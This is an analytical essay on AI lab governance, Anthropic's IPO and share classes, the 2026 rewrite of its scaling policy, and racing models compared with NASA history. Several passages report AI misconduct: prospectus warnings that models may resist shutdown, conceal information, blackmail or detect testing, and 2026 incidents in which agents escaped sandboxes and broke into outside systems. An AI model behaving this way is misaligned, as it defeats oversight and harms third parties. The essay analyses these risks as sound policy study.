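OpenAI's history shows how safety staff can lose out when a company divides its resources between safety and products. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, which would work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike moved to Anthropic. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for its GPT-4o model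 into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI accepted that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company increasingly uses Claude to help build the next Claude, so a flaw in one model could pass unnoticed into its successors. It may also discover a model's dangerous abilities only after release and have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", in a passage quoted by The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. By then customers would rely on the model, so caution would cost the company more than it would have before the release.

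Other risk factors are that the models might resist being shut down, conceal information or resort to something like blackmail. They might also notice that researchers are testing them, which Anthropic calls a significant limit on its ability to judge whether they are safe. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, pointed out to CBS News that Anthropic wants investors' money for increasingly autonomous models even though it admits that safety may not keep up.

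A long list of risks protects a company from shareholders who might later complain that nobody warned them, so it is not strong evidence of good conscience. But Anthropic went further than the law routinely requires when it told prospective shareholders that AI could bring "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and they still bought the shares.

### Who can overrule the investors

Shareholders in an ordinary listed company can replace the directors if profits disappoint, or sell their shares to a buyer who will. Anthropic has largely prevented both. Its prospectus sets out five classes of share with very different powers.

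| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters |
| F | The seven co-founders, jointly | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
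| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. It is meant to have five of them, with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The Trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it can choose a majority of the directors, and they can. The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its two members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

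It is hard to judge how independent the Trust would be in a real dispute. Six weeks before the flotation, loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing the Trust was not public and that one of its four board seats was empty. At that stage, a large enough majority of investors could abolish the Trust, according to Fortune (2026). Mowshowitz thinks that under the new structure, the founders can overrule the Trust if they have the employees' support. The employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Mowshowitz regards the Trust as a good body for general corporate governance, but not one that specialises in AI safety.

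The founders will keep their majority until about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company. For the foreseeable future, the trust premise as applied to Anthropic is therefore mostly a claim about the seven founders. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each of them as holding more than 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the personal motive to chase profit but doesn't remove it, because a larger fortune would let them give more to good causes.

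The share price affects employees too. Anthropic pays them partly in shares, and those who are not founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day of trading. A delay that lowered the price would also make recruitment harder, and the voting rules do not prevent this.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation allows its directors to be cautious, and the prospectus warns that they might delay or abandon profitable opportunities as a result. But they have wide discretion over how to balance profit against the public purpose, and members of the public cannot sue them for getting that balance wrong. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but the shares opened 34% above the offer price. Investors may have accepted that safety would sometimes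 come first, or they may not have expected it to cost them much.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic once made a stricter commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would require. In it, the company promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its protections could handle, even if competitors carried on.

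Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that promise. The new version separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic might still delay a model if it had a clear lead over its competitors and saw a significant risk of catastrophe, but it no longer promises to stop while a rival is close behind. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular Risk Reports.

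Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic would not have helped anyone by stopping while its competitors continued. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do frontier research. The company also said that tests had not produced the clear thresholds for danger it had hoped for in 2023, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could achieve some of the strongest security measures alone.

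Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had seen a draft and told *Time* that Anthropic seemed to be moving into triage because methods of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He liked the plan to publish more, but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

Kaplan's argument about competitors is reasonable, but it could also have been made in 2023, when Anthropic adopted the pledge anyway. The company hoped then that rivals and governments would follow with similar rules. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks, but binding international limits never came. Meanwhile, Anthropic grew from a small start-up into a business with billions in revenue, so a pause would have cost it far more. The competition Kaplan cites and investor pressure would both have given the company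 reason to drop the pledge, and the rewrite alone cannot show which mattered more.

The value of the new policy depends on the Risk Reports, and the first one got a mixed reception. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on whether AI could dangerously speed up AI research, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. The company had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and thought the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. Readers can point out such weaknesses, but they cannot stop the company from training its next model.

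Anthropic may soon face a harder test. It told investors in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, which would bring further safety requirements into force.

By then Amodei had asked for a slowdown himself. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published on 12 September 2026, he argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend). He called for regulation and for coordination across the industry. Earlier that year, The Decoder reported, Anthropic had argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. But Anthropic committed itself to only one of the essay's proposals, admitting outside evaluators.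 Mowshowitz found the same position in the prospectus, where the company treats any slowdown as something for the industry to do together.

The stock market reacted badly at first. Investors feared that laboratories would buy fewer chips if they built models more slowly, and the Nasdaq 100 index of large technology companies lost more than $600 billion in value on 14 and 15 September. Prices rose again once both Amodei and Altman had made clear that they did not intend to cut investment, and enthusiasm for a new Meta product also helped. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and Claude Sonnet 5.5 six days after that.

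Critics suspected a commercial motive for the warnings. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the calls for caution seemed designed to win over investors before the companies went public. He also thought the largest companies could shut out smaller rivals by presenting themselves as the safest choice. This is possible, but the essay at first frightened investors, and a company that wanted only a high share price could have chosen a more reassuring message two months before going public.

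On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise sounds much more like the 2023 pledge than the 2026 policy. But it has no thresholds, so the company alone would decide when it was confident enough.

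### OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, partly to keep investors away from decisions about safety. It found that donations could not pay for large models, so in 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. The subsidiary capped investors' returns, at 100 times the original stake for the earliest investors, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit.

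Later investors wanted ordinary shares. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that led OpenAI's main funding round in 2025, made a large part of its investment conditional on OpenAI restructuring. In October of that year, OpenAI turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and abolished the caps on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

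The attorneys general of Delaware and California secured some safeguards before they allowed the change. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee can also stop a release. On paper this is stricter than the general duty of Anthropic's directors, who may weigh profit even when the question concerns safety. A critic interviewed by Fortune doubted that the agreement would last. He expected OpenAI to go back to the attorneys general and ask for changes if its structure made it difficult to go public.

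Altman has said that OpenAI will not go public in 2026, citing safety. That delays pressure from public shareholders, but the company still has private investors who expect a return, and its record suggests that they can get it to change its structure when it needs their money.

Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024. They said that its only product would be a safe superintelligence, and that this business model would insulate their work from short-term commercial pressures. With nothing to sell yet, the company had no release dates to meet and no customers to lose to a rival's newer model.

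By the end of 2025, investors had put about $3 billion into Safe Superintelligence and valued it at $32 billion, before it had earned anything. They could wait longer than the shareholders of a company that reports quarterly results, though presumably not forever. One of the three founders left for Meta that year. In a November interview, Sutskever said the company might not go straight to superintelligence after all, partly because he saw value in letting the public encounter powerful AI as it developed.

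The bigger difficulty is scale. Anthropic will soon pay SpaceXAI more in one month than Safe Superintelligence had raised in its first year and a half. Sutskever replied in the same interview that his rivals use much of their computing power to serve customers, so the gap in computing power for research is narrower than the gap in total computing power. A small company might make an important discovery by devoting its computing power to research, but it would still struggle to study frontier models, which safety research requires according to the frontier-models argument. Companies can escape commercial pressure more easily if they stop working at the frontier.

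### The pauses of 2026

Companies sometimes delay work on their models despite the pressure to profit, as two did in the summer and autumn of 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It also stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release. Anthropic searched its own records, found that its agents had also broken out of an isolated test, and paused its riskier training environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks.

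OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training escaped a secure environment, reached the internet and sent questions to another company's chatbot. OpenAI abandoned that model's training, paused training of its most capable systems and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

These decisions cost money, which is evidence that investors do not control everything. They do not show why the companies acted, but concern about liability could explain much of it. OpenAI's agents had entered other organisations' computers, including an Australian government health portal, and the company faced lawsuits and official investigations. Continuing as before would have looked reckless in court. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, so it has little prospect of passing the cost to someone else.

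Reputation matters for much the same reasons. Reuters counted more than 15 incidents involving OpenAI within two months, and a business that uses an AI agent wants to know that the agent will not attack a stranger's website. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems at OpenAI, gave reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra that a customer would understand: the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done. Shelving it was good for safety, but it may also have been ordinary quality control. OpenAI released a different model that same month.

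Conscience is the hardest motive to detect, because a company that fears a lawsuit will describe its decision in the same words as one that fears doing harm. The best evidence would be a delay that lost the company money and that it chose without outside pressure, over a danger only it knew about. Anthropic's decision in 2022 to hold back the first Claude comes close. The delay hurt Anthropic commercially, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won an enormous number of users. But Anthropic had few customers then and no contracts worth hundreds of billions.

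The pauses of 2026 followed incidents that had already harmed other organisations or were likely to become public. However, OpenAI discovered the September escape itself, and it abandoned a training run over an agent that seems to have done little damage. Legal risk alone would not obviously have required this, though the company was also under intense scrutiny. Many of its own researchers were worried too. Companies depend on their researchers, who can resign publicly, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic that month and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives".

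Most of the pauses with a known length lasted weeks, whereas Amodei wrote in his essay of a year or two. The evidence suggests that a company under investor pressure can pause briefly after a visible failure. No frontier company has yet accepted a long delay over a still-theoretical danger while its competitors kept going.

### A model of private and public ownership

The economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny studied a similar problem in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), using prisons as their main example. A government can pay a company to run a prison or employ a manager to run it. Either way, a contract can specify the number of beds and meals but cannot fully describe good treatment of prisoners. The company might save money by hiring poorly trained guards, and no clause would clearly forbid it.

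In their model, whoever runs the service can put effort into two things. An amount of effort *e* spent on cutting costs saves *c(e)* but damages quality by *b(e)*. An amount *i* spent on improving quality produces a benefit *β(i)*. Society would do best if the manager chose *e* and *i* to maximise the total gain:

c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i

A private owner can cut costs without asking permission. It keeps the whole saving and ignores the damage to quality. To profit from an improvement it has to negotiate a higher price with the government, and the two sides split the benefit equally. The owner therefore maximises:

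c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i

A public manager needs the government's approval for any change, and the government can replace the manager and keep part of the idea. Let λ, a number between 0 and 1, be the fraction of the gain that the government would lose without this particular manager. The manager maximises:

½λ[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i

The private owner ignores the damage from cost cutting, *b(e)*, and so cuts costs too far. The public manager takes the damage into account, but receives such a small share of any gain that he or she does too little to cut costs or make improvements. Private ownership produces more improvements than public ownership, though still fewer than would be best.

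To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose any change takes effort worth 4. One possible change, such as cutting a month of safety tests, is harmful but saves 10. Another, such as a better way to monitor AI agents, is an improvement worth 20 to the customer. A company keeps all of the saving and half the value of the improvement, so it gains 10 from each, or 6 after subtracting the effort, and makes both changes. Suppose also that λ is 0.2, so that a public manager keeps a tenth of any net gain. The manager would gain 2 from the improvement and at most 1 from the saving. Both are less than the effort of 4, so the manager makes neither change.

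Before counting the harm from cutting the tests, the company's two changes produce a gain of 22, which is 30 in benefits less 8 in effort. Society is better off with the company if that harm is less than 22, and with the manager who did nothing if it is more. More generally, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny favoured public provision where hidden cost-cutting could do serious damage and innovation mattered less, and private provision where innovation mattered more or where contracts and competition could protect quality.

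Frontier AI fits both descriptions, because a skipped test might lead to a disaster and safety research consists largely of innovation. But the government in the prison model pays for better quality, whereas much of the benefit of safer AI goes to people who are not the company's customers, which weakens the case for companies. If the monitoring method is worth 20 to the public but adds only 3 to what customers will pay, the company loses 1 by developing it and has no financial reason to do so, but it still makes the harmful saving. Liability can change that result by making the company pay for harm, and so can founders who care about more than money. That is why the motives behind the 2026 pauses matter.

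The model doesn't offer much support for a state lab either. The frontier-models argument depends on an organisation that develops useful safety methods and refuses to cut the tests. The public manager refuses to cut them but has little reason to develop the methods. A government could offer larger rewards for success, but a manager with a large bonus for producing the best AI model would start to behave like the company. The model also assumes that public managers respond only to money and that their government wants what is best for society. A real government might have other reasons for wanting a frontier AI model, and might want it badly enough to cut the tests itself.

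## National prestige and rivalry between states

A state lab has no shareholders, but the government funding it may want to beat other governments, which can also be a reason to skip tests. A government may want a frontier model for security, to defend the country or threaten an enemy; for economic gain, to help local firms produce or export more; or for prestige with other states and its own public.

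The substitutes a government would accept can help distinguish these motives. If it only wanted more productive hospitals, it could buy a good model from abroad. If it feared foreign code-breakers, a model that worked in secret might be enough. Neither would bring much prestige, because people can only admire an achievement they know about, and they admire it most when no other country has matched it. The test is imperfect because a government may also publicize a model for security, just as armed forces display weapons to deter attacks.

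### Why states build nuclear weapons

Leaders who want admiration usually talk about security, so their statements are poor evidence of their motives. The political scientist Scott Sagan tried to get past this problem in the case of nuclear weapons. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, compared the history of several weapons programmes with three explanations:

- **The security model.** A state builds the bomb to meet a military threat that it cannot meet in another way. Its weapons then threaten another state, which builds its own.
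- **The domestic politics model.** Laboratories, military units and politicians push for the bomb because it helps their budgets or careers. They use foreign threats to justify a project they already wanted.
- **The norms model.** Leaders build the bomb because they believe that a modern or great state has one, much as it has a flag, an airline and an Olympic team.

Sagan's norms model mainly covers prestige abroad, while prestige at home also matters in domestic politics. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, when support for its prime minister, Indira Gandhi, was at a record low. Her defence minister learned of the final decision only ten days before the explosion. In a poll the next month, 90% of the people who knew about the test said they were proud of it, and Gandhi's support rose by a third. Sagan admits there is no firm evidence of her motive, and breaking a railway strike may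 also have helped her.

France is his main example of a country that built the bomb for prestige. It began secret weapons research in December 1954, before the Suez crisis of 1956, which is usually given as the reason it decided it needed the bomb. In that crisis, American economic pressure and a Soviet nuclear threat forced France to withdraw its troops from Egypt. Britain had to withdraw as well, although it already had the bomb. Several other European countries, including West Germany, Italy and Sweden, faced a Soviet threat at least as great and never built nuclear weapons. When a military strategist sent President Charles de Gaulle a book on nuclear doctrine, de Gaulle replied that the only important question was whether France would remain France.

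Suez happened too late to be the original cause, but the French already had reason to fear the Soviet Union in 1954. The comparison with West Germany is also imperfect, because West Germany had promised its allies that year not to make nuclear weapons. Farago (2025) argues in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* that security concerns lie behind both domestic politics and norms, so Sagan's alternatives cannot replace the security model. Sagan himself claimed only that each model explained some cases well and others badly.

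States can also gain prestige by holding back. Ukraine had more than 4,000 Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory when it became independent in 1991, and gave them all up by 1996. By then most states had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the countries newly seeking nuclear weapons were ones such as North Korea and Iraq. Ukrainian officials argued that renouncing the weapons would raise their country's standing. Economic pressure and American payments also influenced the decision. Russia has since invaded Ukraine, so a government today might conclude that the standing was not worth giving up the weapons.

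### Being first and being seen

The early space race illustrates why caution brings so little prestige. In January 1961, NASA launched a chimpanzee called Ham on a rocket that burned its fuel too fast and carried him much farther than planned. The engineer Wernher von Braun and his team insisted on one more uncrewed flight before they would launch an astronaut, and that flight went well on 24 March. On 12 April the Soviet Union sent Yuri Gagarin into orbit, and Alan Shepard became the first American in space three weeks later. Without the extra test, Shepard might have been the first human in space, although his flight lasted only 15 minutes and did not reach orbit.

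The engineers had good reason to want the test, but because it went well, the public saw only a delay, and nobody could point to an accident it had prevented. A laboratory that spends six months checking an AI model for deception has the same difficulty. Outsiders may never hear about a fault the researchers find and correct, but everyone will hear that a rival has released a better model.

### A model of racing

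*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of competition mathematically. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

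A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, the loss it suffers when a rival wins. The team does not care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Here is an invented example with two teams. The rival's safety is fixed at 0.9. If our team also chooses 0.9, it wins with probability 0.4. If it cuts its safety to 0.7, it wins with probability 0.6. Its expected value is then:

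At safety 0.9: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.9 × (1 − e) = 0.90 − 0.54e

At safety 0.7: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9 × (1 − e) = 0.78 − 0.36e

Cutting safety pays when 0.18*e* is more than 0.12, which means when *e* is more than 2/3.

| Enmity *e* | Value at safety 0.9 | Value at safety 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 2/3 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

The cut raises the overall chance of disaster from 10% to 22%. If the rival then makes the same cut, the chance of disaster reaches 30% and our team's chance of winning falls back to 40%, so neither team has gained an advantage.

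To add prestige to the example, suppose that safe AI is worth 1 to a state whoever builds it, and that building it first brings extra prestige worth *p*. Rescaling the values so that a win is worth 1 gives *e* = *p*/(1 + *p*), which exceeds 2/3 only if *p* is more than 2. Prestige alone would have to be worth over twice as much as all the other benefits of safe AI, which seems a lot even for a leader who valued prestige as highly as de Gaulle did. A state that also feared military defeat could exceed 2/3 much more easily.

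The threshold is lower when a team distrusts its rival. If our team believes that its rival's safety is only 0.6, cutting precautions is worthwhile once *e* is more than 1/2. This is a problem for the argument that training frontier models serves safety, because a safety-focused company and a government with its own laboratory both tend to believe that they are more careful than their rivals, and that belief makes each more willing to cut its own precautions in order to win.

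Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out the equilibrium of a race, in which each team has adjusted to the others. In the simplest case, *n* teams have the same enmity, and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. Capabilities range from 0 to a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is high, capability decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners on safety.

A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Each extra win is worth *se*, the difference between its own safe win and a rival's. But the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when:

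s = µ/(en)

If *µ* is at least as large as *en*, which is enmity multiplied by the number of teams, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, their safety level depends on *en*. With *µ* = 1, five companies with an enmity of 0.4 and two states with an enmity of 1 both have a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. A government that merged its country's companies into one laboratory would reduce the number of teams, but it could lose the whole safety benefit if the merged laboratory cared much more about beating a foreign rival.

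The race is more dangerous when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when neither team knows either team's capability and 67% when both teams know both. Teams that compete for prestige tend to spread this information because they have to show people what they have built.

### Do states or companies have more enmity?

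States probably have higher enmity when they are military rivals. A government that loses the race may fear that the winner will use its AI to dominate it, and no court or regulator has authority over both. If it would rather risk a disaster than live under a rival's AI, its enmity is above 1, which is higher than Armstrong and his co-authors allowed. Britain, as an American ally, would presumably mind an American victory much less than a Chinese one.

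A company, its employees and its investors can all share in a rival's success. Google competes with Anthropic but also owns a large stake in it, so it would profit if Anthropic won. Employees can move to the rival, and investors can hold shares in several developers. A company with large computing bills might still go bankrupt if a rival took its customers, and its managers may care about that almost as much as a government does about losing an arms race. American companies also worry about China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI.

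A state lab would therefore probably enter the race with more hostility toward its rivals than a company would, at least if it belonged to the United States or China, though a Swiss state lab might have very little.

The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that every team has the same enmity, although Armstrong and his co-authors suggest letting it vary and adding uncertainty about capability and safety. It also assumes one winner and one decisive finish, whereas AI companies have repeatedly overtaken each other. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, but some safety research, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, has made AI models more useful. The teams also have no chance to learn from a small accident before a large one, whereas the American space programme did.

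### Kennedy, Webb and Apollo

On 21 November 1962 President John F. Kennedy met James Webb, the head of NASA, to discuss Apollo, the programme to land people on the Moon. Kennedy recorded the conversation. According to the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, which Dwayne Day prepared, they considered whether to spend over $400 million more that year. In theory the money would bring the first landing forward from October 1967 to May 1967, but Webb doubted that it would save much time.

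Kennedy and Webb disagreed more seriously about what Apollo was for. Kennedy asked whether the Moon landing was NASA's top priority, and Webb said it was one of several. Webb wanted the United States to be "preeminent" in space, which he took to include scientific research and powerful rockets. Kennedy replied that the country had been claiming preeminence for years and nobody believed it, because the Soviet Union had the more impressive rocket and had launched the first satellite. He mentioned a $125 million instrument at Stanford, a particle accelerator, that supposedly made America number one in the world. He couldn't remember what it was, and said "nobody knows anything about it".

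Kennedy told Webb that reaching the Moon second would be "like being second any time" and that other space research could wait six or nine months. He said he was "not that interested in space". He mentioned defence as a reason for the spending, but also said the Soviet Union had made space a test of the two political systems.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, objected that NASA knew almost nothing about the surface of the Moon and could cause a "terrible disaster" by landing there. He wanted to give the highest priority to research that would help engineers learn what conditions a spacecraft would meet. Kennedy agreed to this for research essential to the landing but considered everything else secondary.

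A state lab that wanted prestige might divide safety research in the same way. It would fund work that prevented an embarrassing failure on launch day, such as testing whether a model follows instructions in a public demonstration, but could more easily postpone work on how a model might behave several generations later. Webb told Kennedy that it was "very hard to draw a line", and argued that NASA needed the science to understand the environment in which Apollo would fly.

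Kennedy left the question of money open that morning. Webb had pushed back against the president's desire for speed, arguing that a crash programme would produce confusion and waste. A public official can therefore resist pressure for prestige, at least with good technical arguments and allies in Congress, as Webb had.

NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* adds that there was no solid evidence at the time of a Soviet programme to land on the Moon, and that the Soviet Union had not yet committed to one. Kennedy was therefore racing a competitor that had not properly started. AI laboratories could likewise overestimate secret foreign projects, although underestimating them would also be harmful.

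Kennedy also looked for ways out of the race. Ten days after announcing the goal of a Moon landing in 1961, he suggested a joint mission to Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, and repeated the idea at the United Nations in September 1963. That month he also told Webb that the Moon programme needed a military use or it would "look like a stunt", according to the JFK Library (2011). By then, Kennedy apparently no longer thought prestige alone justified Apollo's cost.

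NASA cut tests to meet Kennedy's deadline of landing on the Moon by the end of the decade. In 1963 a new manager, George Mueller, calculated that at the existing pace the first landing might not take place until 1971. He reduced the planned uncrewed flights of the Saturn V, the Moon rocket, from six to three, and NASA flew only two. Engineers tested all the rocket's stages together instead of adding them one at a time. This worked and saved time, so the cut may have been good engineering, but the deadline prompted it.

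On 27 January 1967 a cabin fire killed three astronauts during a launch pad test. NASA did not fly a crew for about 20 months afterwards. Engineers replaced the pure oxygen in the cabin at launch with a less flammable mixture, removed materials that burned easily and designed a hatch that opened much faster. NASA accepted the delay even though it still expected Soviet competition and risked missing its goal of a Moon landing by the end of the decade. It landed astronauts there in July 1969.

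NASA's pause after the Apollo 1 fire in January 1967 is strong evidence that a government racing for prestige can stop to fix a safety problem. A second fire would have humiliated the United States, so prestige was a reason to fix the spacecraft. The Soviet Union also stopped flying crews for about 18 months after the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died in April 1967, so NASA lost less ground by pausing than it could have known in January. But NASA made the repairs after three astronauts had died. After flights resumed, it sent astronauts around the Moon on the Saturn V's first flight with a crew, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would get there first.

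### Challenger and Columbia

NASA's later accidents make it harder to blame its safety failures on rivalry alone. In January 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart after hot gas escaped through a faulty seal, and all seven people on board died. NASA had published a plan to fly 24 missions a year by 1990. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, even the nine missions of 1985 had strained the programme, because NASA had not provided enough resources for its schedule. The commission also found that managers had required a contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe, when they should have required proof that it was safe.

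The Shuttle carried private satellites as well as government ones, so NASA, a state agency, faced some of the pressures of a business. The Cold War was also still going on in 1986, but it had ended by the time NASA lost Columbia in February 2003. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged Columbia's wing at launch, and the Shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another crew of seven.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) traced the accident partly to pressure to deliver Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, by 19 February 2004. NASA headquarters gave employees a screensaver that counted down to that date. By December 2002 the schedule had no spare time. Managers planned work over the holidays and skipped or postponed some tests they had previously called requirements, but still expected to be a month or two late. Foam had struck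 part of another Shuttle in October, and managers had decided it did not threaten safety.

No foreign government was about to launch a rival to Node 2. The board noted that NASA had lost the political support that Soviet competition brought, and had then tried to carry out an ambitious programme on a shrinking budget. The Shuttle's budget had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. NASA's past prestige may still have done some harm. The board described how Apollo's success had left employees with an image of NASA as a "perfect place", which made its faults harder for them to see.

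Cowing (2003), in *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*, quotes the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, as saying that every manager denied there was any schedule pressure, while every ordinary worker reported a lot of it. The head of a state lab might sincerely tell a minister that nobody was rushing and still be wrong.

After Challenger, NASA took 32 months to redesign the rocket joint and fly again. Most of the pauses by AI companies in 2026 lasted weeks. A state lab could pause for longer because it would not lose paying customers, and the space programme suggests that governments sometimes do. But the comparison makes NASA look better than it should, because both Shuttle accidents killed people in public view, while the incidents behind the AI pauses mostly involved break-ins to computer systems.

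### The United States and China in 2025 and 2026

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. In the order, he described the United States as being in "a race for global technology dominance" and compared the effort's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, compared it to Apollo. Trump directed the Department of Energy to combine government data and supercomputers to train scientific AI models and build AI agents to help with experiments. The department had 270 days to demonstrate a first version on at least one scientific problem.

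The language is much grander than the task. Scientific models that help design materials or plan experiments are useful, and a government can value them without caring who else has them. Genesis is also not a plan for a state lab that trains the most capable general models. The comparisons to the Manhattan Project and Apollo do not quite match each other, since the first was a secret military project and the second needed an audience to achieve its main purpose. But by announcing a race for dominance, Trump made it harder for officials to accept a delay, because the public may see any delay as a sign that the country is losing.

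In September 2026, after Amodei had called for a slower pace, Trump refused to impose one. CBS News and the Associated Press reported that he promised never to "stifle" AI and said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". His refusal fits the prestige explanation, but it fits equally well if he feared Chinese military power, wanted the economic growth, or believed that the companies could manage the risks. On 29 September he and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which had no legal force.

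The best evidence against an uncontrolled race came in the same week. After a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping of China, the American government announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks, with the next planned for no later than November. If each side learns of the other's dangerous failures, both may take more precautions without having to agree on who should lead. Armstrong and his co-authors recommend building trust between rivals for much the same reason, since it reduces enmity and makes agreements possible.

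Talks of this kind do not require either country to slow down. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war, and they went on building missiles for decades. The link still gave them a way to prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a war. The AI channel could be valuable in the same way, but it offers little reassurance that either country would delay a model its own researchers considered unsafe.

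Even the name of the talks had some political value. Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both governments had agreed to the term, but China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. Reuters and Axios reported that the two governments agreed on the substance, so the difference in wording may not matter much.

Some governments have tried to gain prestige from safety itself. In November 2023 Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including Britain, the United States and China, agreed a joint declaration. Britain also advertised its new AI Safety Institute as the first in the world, and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted the country to become the home of AI safety regulation. Ukraine similarly hoped to win respect by giving up its nuclear weapons, although Britain had no frontier model to sacrifice. The enthusiasm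 soon faded. France called the next major summit, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit, and Britain and the United States declined to sign its declaration.

A treaty could make restraint more prestigious, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with nuclear weapons. Without one, a government that delays a model has to hope other governments will admire it for being careful, and its opponents at home can accuse it of falling behind.

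### Status inside companies

Companies compete for prestige too. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether to start a Manhattan Project for AI. Altman might have had good reasons to distrust Google's intentions, but his concern was with who would be first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

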